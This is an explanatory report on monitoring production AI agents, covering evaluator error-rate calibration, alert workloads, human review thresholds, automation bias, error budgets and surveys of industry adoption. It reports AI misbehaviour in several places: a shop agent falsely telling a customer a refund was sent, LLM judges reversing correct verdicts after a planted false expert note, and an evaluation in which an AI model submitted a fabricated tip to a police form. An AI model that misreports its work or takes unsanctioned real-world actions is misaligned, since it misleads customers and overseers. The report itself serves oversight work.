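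Brown and colleagues tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the agent's files. They added a false claim to the prompt that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judges then reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the run. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

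A fault stated as fact in a note influenced judges much more than a request to check for it, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the harm but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

The shop should therefore keep the result of a cheaper first check out of the evaluator's prompt. In the rubric, it should ask "Does the payment system contain this refund?" without suggesting that the agent probably invented one.

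### From flags to a failure rate

A firm that knows its evaluator's error rates can work back from the flagged share to the failure rate. If *b* is the true failure rate, the share of outputs that the evaluator flags is

*s* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

The first term is the bad outputs that it catches, and the second is the good ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

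Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and that the evaluator catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 160 bad outputs and 490 good ones, or 6.5% of the total. The formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Here is what the same 6.5% would imply under other assumptions:

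| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimated error rate by about 1.3 points, while an error of ten points in the detection rate changes it by only 0.2 to 0.3. The false-alarm rate matters more because there are 49 good outputs for every bad one. If the false-alarm rate were really 6.5%, every flag could be a false alarm and the agent might have made no errors.

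### What a calibration set adds

A *calibration set* is a sample of outputs that both people and the evaluator have labelled. The firm calculates *d* from the bad outputs in the set and *f* from the good ones, and then puts both into the formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. Apart from small adjustments for limited samples, the standard error is

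√[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *b*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*d* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of outputs that the evaluator scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. The three terms are the uncertainty in the flagged share, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

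In simulations with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated as if the judge's verdicts were all correct almost never did.

The interval can still be too wide to be useful. With 100 bad and 100 good outputs in the shop's calibration set, the estimate is 2% plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the shop should spend most of its labelling effort on good outputs. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs.

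The shop could also have people label a random sample and ignore the evaluator. At a failure rate of 2%, this would be more precise:

| Outputs that people label | Margin with the evaluator and correction | Margin from a random sample without it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (100 bad, 100 good for calibration) | ±5.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| 2,100 (100 bad, 2,000 good for calibration) | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points |

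Lee and colleagues give a condition for when an evaluator is worth using. An evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time if half of the outputs are bad, and about 98% of the time if 2% are bad. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

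The bad outputs in the set should come from a random sample or another source that doesn't depend on the evaluator. If they were all outputs the evaluator had already flagged, its detection rate would appear to be 100%.

The labels also have to be accurate. In one benchmark that Li used, two experts agreed on only 89% of runs. If the shop's reviewers wrongly marked 1% of good outputs as bad, a true failure rate of 2% would be measured as about 3%.

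### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

With few human labels, the measured error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *constrained maximum likelihood*, which estimates *b*, *d* and *f* together instead of measuring *d* and *f* first and then correcting the flagged share. It searches for the values that best explain both the outputs with human and judge labels and the much larger number with only a judge's label.

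The method constrains *d* and *f* to ranges it calculates from the human labels. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 good outputs, the range for *f* is roughly 3% to 8.5%. The range narrows with more labels.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without such ranges, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A second version grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which makes a typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

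The method makes better use of a few hundred labels but still needs them. In the shop's example, the range includes false-alarm rates of 3% and 6.5%, which imply failure rates of 4.5% and zero respectively. If a range excludes the judge's true error rate, the estimate can also stay wrong no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the agent's failure rate changes, but it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Li tested this assumption with 35 coding agents on 250 software problems, where automated tests show whether each agent's code works. Three judge models read the code, using the same prompt throughout. GPT-6 Sol missed between 2% and 69% of the failures, depending on the agent, with a median of 40%. The medians for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were both about 66%.

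The judges missed more failures when the agents were more capable, probably because a stronger agent's mistakes look more convincing. When Li compared agents on the same problems, the correlation between capability and missed failures averaged 0.82, and a later test with eight configurations of other agent software showed the same pattern. These judges could not run the code, and judges with better evidence might be more stable, but Li found a similar tendency in 15 evaluators of web agents.

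This makes it risky to reuse an old calibration after an update. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old one, the average error rose to 19.5 points. In one update, the true success rate fell by 0.4 points, but two judges' estimates showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

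The shop could make the opposite mistake. Suppose an update cuts its agent's failure rate from 2% to 1%, but the new replies are longer and the evaluator's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%. The evaluator now flags 6.7% of outputs. If the shop still uses the evaluator's old error rates, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.3%, so the better agent appears worse.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), however, reports that calibration improved predictions of whether individual runs had succeeded, even for agents left out of the calibration data. An old calibration may therefore be better than none for interpreting a single verdict, but still too inaccurate for comparing two versions. Bodhwani and colleagues found that their own recalibration did not transfer to new cases. They recommend a new check whenever the configuration changes, rather than on a fixed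 schedule.

| What changes | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or tools | Label new outputs and measure both error rates again |
| The judge's model, prompt or evidence | Score the existing labelled outputs again and recalculate both rates |
| Customers, products or policies | Label a sample of the new kind of conversation |
| Nothing that the firm knows of | Regularly score a fixed labelled set again and label a few recent outputs |

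The fixed set can reveal that a vendor has changed the judge without telling anyone. But as Li points out, it contains only old outputs, so the firm needs the recent labels to detect whether the *agent's* new outputs have become harder to judge. Small samples of these labels will detect only large changes. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the firm needs people to label about 1,800 good outputs.

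To test an update before release, it is more efficient to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and have people label both sets of results, as Li recommends. Adding the judge's verdicts to the calculation narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% in Li's main test with 80 labelled tasks.

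## Alerts and the human supervisor

An evaluator agent can mark the false $120 refund message as a failure within seconds, but the customer does not get the refund until a supervisor acts. Software can involve the supervisor in three ways. An *alert* notifies them that an output or a trend needs attention, while the agent carries on. An *escalation* hands the case to a person, who finishes it instead of the agent. An *approval request* pauses the agent before a particular action until a person allows or refuses it.

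| | In the headphones example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | "The reply confirms a refund, but the payment system has none" | The false message stands |
| Escalation | An employee takes over the conversation | The customer waits |
| Approval request | "Refund $120 to this card?" | The software should refuse the payment |

The firm has to settle the last column in advance. If an unanswered approval request counts as approval after ten minutes, the agent will make its riskiest payments without human review when staff are busiest.

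### How much work the alerts create

Suppose again that an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day, 200 of them bad, and that calibration has shown that the evaluator catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

Of the 650 alerts, 160 are correct, so precision is about 25%. If each alert takes four minutes to review, all 650 take 43 hours, which is more than five people can do in an eight-hour day. Four minutes is optimistic for a long trace. At the ten minutes Trajel's reviewers needed, the same alerts would take 108 hours.

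Even a slight shortage of reviewers causes delays that grow over time. Five reviewers can clear 600 of the 650 alerts that arrive each day, leaving 50. After 30 days the backlog is 1,500, and a new alert waits two and a half days before anyone opens it.

Fewer false alarms would help far more than a higher detection rate. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2%, the supervisor would receive 356 alerts, 45% of them correct, and would need 24 hours to review them. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would catch 20 more bad outputs but leave the workload almost unchanged.

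The shop can also group alerts that have the same cause. If 80 of the 160 correct alerts come from one outdated returns page, a supervisor can find the cause by reading two or three of them, though someone still has to write to all 80 customers.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review makes sense when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the output is bad, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the chance that the reviewer fixes it and *c* the cost of the review. The shop should review the output if

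*prL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*rL*).

At $60 an hour, four minutes of a reviewer's time costs $4. If reviewers fix 90% of the bad outputs they see, the thresholds are as follows:

| Loss from a bad output | Review if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 44% |
| $50 | 9% |
| $200 | 2.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% |

An average alert in the example has a 25% chance of being correct, so it is worth reviewing only if the possible loss exceeds about $18. An average unflagged output has a 0.4% chance of being bad, so it is worth reviewing only if the possible loss exceeds about $1,040.

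Suppose that 150 of the 650 alerts concern payments, where each real error loses the shop $200, and 500 concern minor details, where each loses $10. If precision is the same for both kinds, reviewing the payment alerts costs $600 and prevents about $6,600 in losses. Reviewing the others costs $2,000 and prevents about $1,100. The shop should spend ten hours reviewing the payment alerts and use the other alerts only to look for common causes.

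Delays and reviewer mistakes both raise the threshold. If reviewers reach an alert a day late and can prevent only 30% of the losses, the threshold for a $200 loss rises from 2.2% to 6.7%. If they reach it on time but wrongly reverse 5% of good outputs, at a cost of $20 each time, the threshold rises from 2.2% to 2.8% for a $200 loss, and to 50% for a $10 loss.

The third is deciding whose loss to count. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant may cost the firm almost nothing that it can see but cost the applicant a year's salary. A firm that counts only its own losses would rarely review a rejection.

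The chance of an error also has to reflect how often errors actually occur, so the shop can't take it directly from the stated confidence of an overconfident judge such as GPT-6 Sol. The shop can correct for the overconfidence by grouping its labelled outputs by stated confidence and calculating what fraction of each group was bad.

### Who reviews what

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams about the agents they run. Every team that used a judge combined it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score, experts review the low-confidence responses, and the team checks a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams has an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval. The natural feedback on its work is a financial loss or a delayed approval, which arrives late.

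Routing by confidence alone ignores the size of the loss. A $5,000 refund with a 5% chance of error deserves a review, but a greeting with a 40% chance of being clumsy does not. The shop could multiply the chance of error by the loss it would cause, and send reviewers the cases with the largest expected loss first. Cases that need special knowledge, such as a dispute over a damaged medical device, should go to someone who has it, since an untrained reviewer would have a much lower fix rate.

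Some teams give people the final decision on actions. One team's agent recommends repairs to computer systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Another's can only read data and write bug reports, so it cannot damage a live system even if its diagnosis is wrong. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 systems could work in the background, so waiting for a person is often acceptable. Waiting is much harder for the voice agents in the study, which have to answer at the speed of a conversation.

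### Checking what the evaluator passed

The random sample of high-confidence cases is the only part of this routing that can reveal what the evaluator misses. But misses are rare, so a small sample may contain none. In the example, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged outputs are bad. If reviewers check 200 of them, the chance that the sample contains no miss is

(1 − 40/9,350)²⁰⁰ ≈ 42%.

A clean sample would therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator is working well, because it would still be compatible with up to about 140 misses that day. The sample would need about 700 outputs, or 47 hours of reading, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 misses.

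Reviewers can also overlook an unflagged bad output that is in their sample. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a trace is a different task, but fewer than 1% of the shop's unflagged outputs are bad. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the bad ones, the chance of finding none in a sample of 200 outputs would rise from 42% to 55%.

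If the shop pools five daily samples of 200 outputs each, the chance that they contain no miss is only about 1.4%. The shop could also concentrate on outputs where errors are costly. Suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged outputs are replies about refunds and that they contain 20 of the 40 misses. A sample of 200 from this group has only about a 1% chance of containing no miss. This sample would not represent the other outputs, so the shop should also keep a smaller random sample of those.

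The shop can check its reviewers by inserting a few known errors into their work without telling them which ones they are. The share they catch estimates their fix rate, an input to the threshold formula. These test cases must stay out of real customers' conversations and the agent's failure statistics.

### Alerts on trends

Some problems show up only across many outputs. If an update makes an agent slightly worse, each additional error triggers an alert like any other, and a supervisor who handles alerts one by one may never notice the increase. A firm can therefore also set an alert on the share of outputs that fail.

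Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, published in September 2026, applies the *service level objective* (SLO), an idea from monitoring large computer services, to AI agents. The SLO is a target that a firm sets for the share of outputs that pass a check. If the judge scores outputs from one to five, the firm might count four and above as a pass. The post recommends separate targets for behaviours such as groundedness, toxicity and cost.

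The *error budget* is the share of failures that the target allows:

error budget = 1 − target.

A target of 98% leaves a budget of 2%, or 6,000 failures in 30 days if the agent produces 10,000 outputs a day. The *burn rate* is the share of outputs currently failing divided by the share the budget allows. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, the budget lasts exactly the full period at a burn rate of 1 and half the period at a rate of 2, while a 30-day budget lasts about two days at a rate of 14.4. Grafana Labs' documentation suggests paging the engineer on call when the budget is burning fast and opening a ticket when it is burning slowly.

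This works well for server errors, which software can count almost perfectly. An evaluator's flags are much less accurate. The agent in the example has a true failure rate of 2%, so it exactly meets a target of 98%. But the evaluator flags 6.5% of its outputs, which gives a burn rate of 3.25, so the 30-day budget appears to run out after nine days.

The shop could instead set the budget a little above the usual share of flags, at 8%. Here is what would happen if the agent got worse while the evaluator's error rates stayed the same:

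| True failure rate | Share flagged | Burn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.8 |
| 4% | 8% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 80% | 10 |

Doubling the number of failures would raise the burn rate only from 0.8 to 1.0. An alert set at a burn rate of 14.4 would never go off, even if every output were bad. With a threshold of 2, it would go off when about 15% of outputs were bad.

Comparing the share of flagged outputs with its usual level works better for smaller changes. With 10,000 outputs a day, the evaluator normally flags about 650, and chance typically shifts this number by about 25. If the failure rate doubled, the evaluator would flag about 800, which would stand out within a day. At a shop with 200 conversations a day, the same doubling would raise flags from 13 to 16 a day, which could easily be chance, so the shop would have to combine several weeks of data.

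A change in the judge can look just like a change in the agent. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026), a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, therefore proposes two budgets. The fast budget uses the judge's scores and can raise an alert at once. The slow budget uses outputs that people have graded, and the firm updates it weekly and bases its decisions on it. If the fast budget falls sharply but the graded sample does not, the firm should check the judge before changing the agent. The post recommends recalibrating the judge every quarter, but that is too late if the agent's model or instructions change in between.

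Trend alerts can also help detect unequal treatment. Grafana Labs' documentation describes how a firm can split a measure by category and set an alert for each category. Its examples are groups of servers, but the shop could split the pass rate by the customer's language. Separate alerts would have caught the earlier update that raised the overall pass rate but worsened service for customers who did not write in fluent English.

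Because an error budget counts every failure equally, payments, identity checks and other high-stakes actions also need their own alerts for individual cases.

### Whether people correct the errors they see

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer fixes 90% of bad outputs. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, can make the real figure much lower. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

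Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

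Warnings can help too, but the wording matters. Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most with access to an AI system's answers. When the AI answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with first-person wording, people accepted some of the wrong answers.

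Asking people to think before they see a computer's suggestion may work better than explaining the suggestion to them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide on their own, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chooses review software by asking reviewers which they prefer might choose the wrong one.

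*Alert fatigue* has the opposite effect, leading people who receive many unhelpful alerts to start dismissing useful ones as well. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about patients. For each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

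A reviewer at the shop with automation bias might change some of the 490 good outputs because the evaluator flagged them, and trust unflagged outputs too much. A tired reviewer might dismiss every alert and be right three times out of four. If automation bias or fatigue cut the fix rate from 90% to 50%, the review threshold would rise to 4% for a $200 loss and 80% for a $10 loss.

None of these experiments involved people supervising AI agents at work, and most tested single medical decisions. They are good evidence that a human check can fail in both directions, but the shop would have to measure how often its own reviewers fail.

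### What a reviewer needs to see

The information a reviewer needs depends on the decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, a guide for firms that run agents on Amazon's cloud, distinguishes between judging whether a recommendation is correct and approving a risky action. The agent's confidence can help a reviewer judge a recommendation, because a low score suggests a possible mistake. It is less useful for approving a risky action, since the agent would be unlikely to propose one if its confidence were low. For that decision, the reviewer needs signals that don't depend on the agent, such as a policy check, a comparison with the agent's normal behaviour or a warning that a customer's message may be an attempt to manipulate it.

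AWS also recommends explaining each score in plain language, because reviewers may trust a high number without knowing what it measures. For the same reason, a short alert with the relevant evidence is better than a link to the whole trace. The alert for the headphones run might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Correct the reply, or confirm that it is right |
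| Statement in question | "We have refunded $120 to your card" |
| Evidence | No payment request in the trace, and no refund for this order in the payment system |
| Relevant rule | Full refund for goods that arrive broken |
| Consequence | The customer is waiting for $120 that nobody has sent |
| Past record | 46 of the last 50 alerts from this check were right |
| Possible actions | Send the refund, correct the message, pause the agent, or dismiss with a reason |

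The past record (the figure here is invented) lets the reviewer treat a reliable payment rule differently from a judge that is right one time in four. The source of the evidence also matters, because the agent's own summary of the run could repeat the false claim.

Similar past cases can show that an action is unusual. If the agent has approved 300 refunds for broken headphones, all for $150 or less, a $900 request deserves a closer look. AWS suggests showing such cases next to the new one. However, past decisions can be wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who sees 300 approvals may approve the next one without reading it. Following Buçinca and colleagues, the shop could show the evidence first and reveal the evaluator's verdict only after the reviewer has decided. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for large payments.

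Evaluators should also save the reviewer time. AWS advises using them mainly for things a reviewer couldn't easily check during the review, and gives a check that takes ten seconds as an example of an easy one. AWS sells many of the tools in its guide and offers no test of whether these displays improve decisions, but its advice fits the experiments on human review fairly well.

For a bias alert, the supervisor needs the selection rates, the size of each group, the results of swap tests and an estimate of how easily chance could explain the gap. They also need more authority than someone who edits replies. In the earlier hiring example, the supervisor would have to pause the agent and arrange a new review of all 775 rejected applications from Group 2, which would take about 52 hours even at four minutes each.

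When reviewers give a reason for dismissing an alert, such as "the refund was in another system", engineers can use it to fix the check that raised the alert.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

During an evaluation at Anthropic, an AI model made an error that produced no timely alert. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form.

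ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's message began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near the scene. The model had seen nobody, so the message was a hallucination as well as an unwanted action. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

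Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police had not known about it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department as calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, though ABC News reports that officials did not explain why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That was partly because of a filter on someone else's website. A firm cannot count on such a filter when its own agent sends a false statement to a customer.

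Nearly nine tenths of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the incident, so a faster response after discovery would have saved little time. Requiring approval before the model submitted any form to an outside organisation could have stopped the tip. A simple rule that listed every submitted form could have alerted a supervisor to it the next morning. According to the police, Anthropic has since shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also switched off Claude's internet access in internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

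Delay does more harm when an error repeats. If a faulty update caused the shop's agent to give a false refund message to five customers a day, 360 customers would have received one by the 72nd day. An alert on the first day and a correction on the second would limit the number to about ten.

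## How mature these practices are today

People may call a practice mature because vendors sell tools for it, many firms use it, the industry has agreed on a standard, or someone has shown that it reduces harm. A practice can be mature in one sense but not the others. For example, the headphones shop could buy a popular evaluator that follows every standard and still send as many false refund messages as before if nobody acts on its alerts.

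As of December 2026, vendors sell tools for tracing, hallucination scoring and alerts, and most firms with live agents seem to record what those agents do. Far fewer score live outputs, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether customers are better off.

### Products on sale

Many of the products are very new. In September 2025, Cisco announced that agent monitoring from its subsidiary Splunk was in private preview or soon would be. It went on sale a year later, according to LeMagIT's *Splunk .conf26* (2026). Splunk reported that Cisco has also completed its purchase of Galileo, which makes evaluation software. Splunk planned a November 2026 release for Eval-G1, a set of models meant to score a live interaction in 100 milliseconds, fast enough to check a chat message before the customer sees it. AgentPex took 139 seconds per trace, but a check as fast as Eval-G1's probably can't be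 as thorough.

Twilio, which makes software that businesses use to call and message their customers, released a hallucination detector and a task-completion score on 17 November, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Twilio Adds Hallucination Detection and Task Completion Scoring for AI Agents* (2026). Both are in public beta, so customers can use them but Twilio may still change them. To catch the missing $120 refund, a task-completion score would need access to the payment system.

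Alerting tools are also commercially available. Monte Carlo, a vendor of data-monitoring software, offers monitors that score live outputs with a judge or with rules and alert staff when quality falls below a threshold.

Gartner now treats AI agent monitoring as a market. It published a guide to guardian agents in February 2026 and its first Magic Quadrant for AI agent management platforms that autumn. The Magic Quadrant is a chart that places vendors by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) reproduces the chart, which includes Microsoft, ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce as well as smaller firms such as Lyzr and Gravitee.

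Livingston and Ashoori, writing for IBM, list three strengths that Gartner found in IBM's product: it can measure business results, run under different countries' regulations, and combine observability with guardrails and risk management. None of these shows how many hallucinations the software catches or how many false alarms it raises, so a buyer can't learn either from IBM's place on Gartner's chart.

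A buyer should ask for an evaluator's detection rate and false-alarm rate, preferably measured on the buyer's own conversations. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because if 2% of outputs are bad, an evaluator that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

Software that scores individual replies does not cover bias. A firm can check for bias by building its own swap tests and calculating selection ratios, or by hiring an auditor.

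### What firms say they do

The most detailed adoption figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which is based on a public survey that 1,340 people answered between 18 November and 2 December 2025. LangChain sells software for building and monitoring agents.

| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
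| Evaluation of live runs | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Recording what agents do is much more common than evaluating it. Among survey respondents with agents in production, 94% had some observability and 44.8% evaluated live runs, so at least 49% had observability but did not evaluate live runs. The 44.8% covers any evaluation of live runs, so a firm that scores 1% of its conversations for politeness would count the same as one that checks every refund.

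More recent figures are no higher. In a June 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported by Machine Learning Times, only about a quarter of firms ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, and 17% had no dedicated evaluation tool. Yet 34% let low-risk agents go live with no human involved. Some firms must therefore release agents without human review and without real-time checks on the quality of their live outputs.

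Pan and colleagues provide the most carefully documented study, although its samples are small. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate agents, at 74%, followed by judges at 52% and rules at 42%.

Only 31 people answered that question, so those percentages represent 23, 16 and 13 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share using judges could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. This sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

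All the interviewed teams that used judges also used human review, but four of the 16 survey respondents whose teams used judges reported no human checking. The interviews began with teams at large technology companies that do AI research, and such teams may be more careful than most.

Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of an agent on live traffic. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one had experts label answers from scratch and four adapted existing material such as support tickets. Most teams would therefore have had to label answers from scratch to measure an evaluator's error rates.

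Many firms supervise their agents by limiting them rather than by responding to alerts. In 68% of the deployed systems in the survey, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the firm's own employees, who can often spot a mistake and report it. These limits may work well, but they become less practical as firms give agents longer tasks or have them serve customers.

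It is unclear how many firms respond to alerts in time, because none of the surveys described here reports how many alerts supervisors receive, how quickly they respond or how many errors they fix. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) comes closest, with figures on firms' plans. Among regulated firms with live agents, 42% planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones.

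There is even less evidence on bias monitoring, since none of these surveys gives the share of firms that test their agents for bias. Pan and colleagues asked people to rank five groups of challenges, and 29 did so. Eleven ranked technical performance first, while only one gave first place to the group that covers bias, explainability and accountability. Pan and colleagues point out that a low rank means other problems seemed more urgent, not that this one has been solved. The builders of an agent may also be the wrong people to ask, because a lawyer or personnel manager would often handle a discrimination complaint.

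### Why the surveys disagree

In LangChain's survey, 57% of respondents had agents in production. Sekuj (2026) reports in *New Monte Carlo Research* that nearly half of the engineers and architects surveyed at larger companies were running agents in full production. But in August 2025, Cleanlab found 95 firms with live agents among 1,837 respondents, or 5%.

The difference comes partly from definitions and samples. Cleanlab excluded pilots and counted only agents that dealt with real users, whereas people who answer a LangChain survey are more likely than most to be building agents already. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) argues that the conflicting reports of that year are mostly consistent, given how each one chose its sample and defined its terms. Firms were quickly adopting AI tools they bought, but few of the agents they built themselves got past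 the pilot stage.

The estimated share of firms that evaluate live agent runs depends heavily on the estimated share that have agents in production. Suppose that 45% of firms with agents in production evaluate live runs, as in LangChain's survey. If 57% of all firms have agents in production, about 26% of all firms evaluate live runs. If only 5% have agents in production, about 2% of all firms evaluate live runs.

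Similar questions can also produce different answers. Dynatrace, another monitoring vendor, reports that 57% of respondents use observability for agents in operation, far below LangChain's 94%. VentureBeat's figures changed considerably within three months. In June, when the question concerned low-risk agents, 66% of firms allowed fully automated releases or were preparing to. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports 75% in July and 56% in August for changes made on automated evaluation alone. Firms rarely change their release rules that quickly, so the shift more likely reflects a different mix of respondents than a sudden loss of trust.

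LangChain, Cleanlab, Dynatrace, Monte Carlo and Splunk all sell products in this field. High adoption figures can make potential customers think that competitors are ahead, and low satisfaction figures can make them think there is room for a better tool. Cleanlab found that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and guardrails. This could well be true, but a vendor has reasons to ask that question and to put the answer in its summary.

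Data from monitoring software can avoid some of these problems. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers, which show what their systems did rather than what someone remembered or hoped. But the records leave out firms that don't use Datadog, which presumably include most firms with no monitoring.

### Confidence in catching hallucinations

Splunk's 2026 survey is the largest of those that asked about monitoring hallucinations, with 2,050 respondents from IT operations and engineering in ten countries. Gibson (2026), in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, reports that 85% considered visibility into hallucinations important and 58% said they were effective at it. However, 56% said they could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses.

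Those last two figures add up to 114%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% said they were effective at seeing hallucinations but could not measure response quality. Some may have meant that their software stores the outputs, so someone could look for a hallucination after a complaint. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the 58% as saying they can "reliably catch" an invented answer, which is a much stronger claim.

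Splunk did not test any of this, and the reported results do not show how many respondents' firms have people check outputs that raised no alarm. The 58% is therefore best read as a measure of confidence. The share of firms with a reliable detector is probably lower, because judges missed many errors in published tests.

### Who is responsible

In the same survey, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who is responsible for monitoring AI. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Mark Woods, a technical adviser at Splunk, said that when everyone is responsible for agent observability, no one ends up responsible for it.

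Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Both teams would notice the loop, but a false refund message causes no slowdown or security warning. The customer service staff who could recognise it may have no access to traces.

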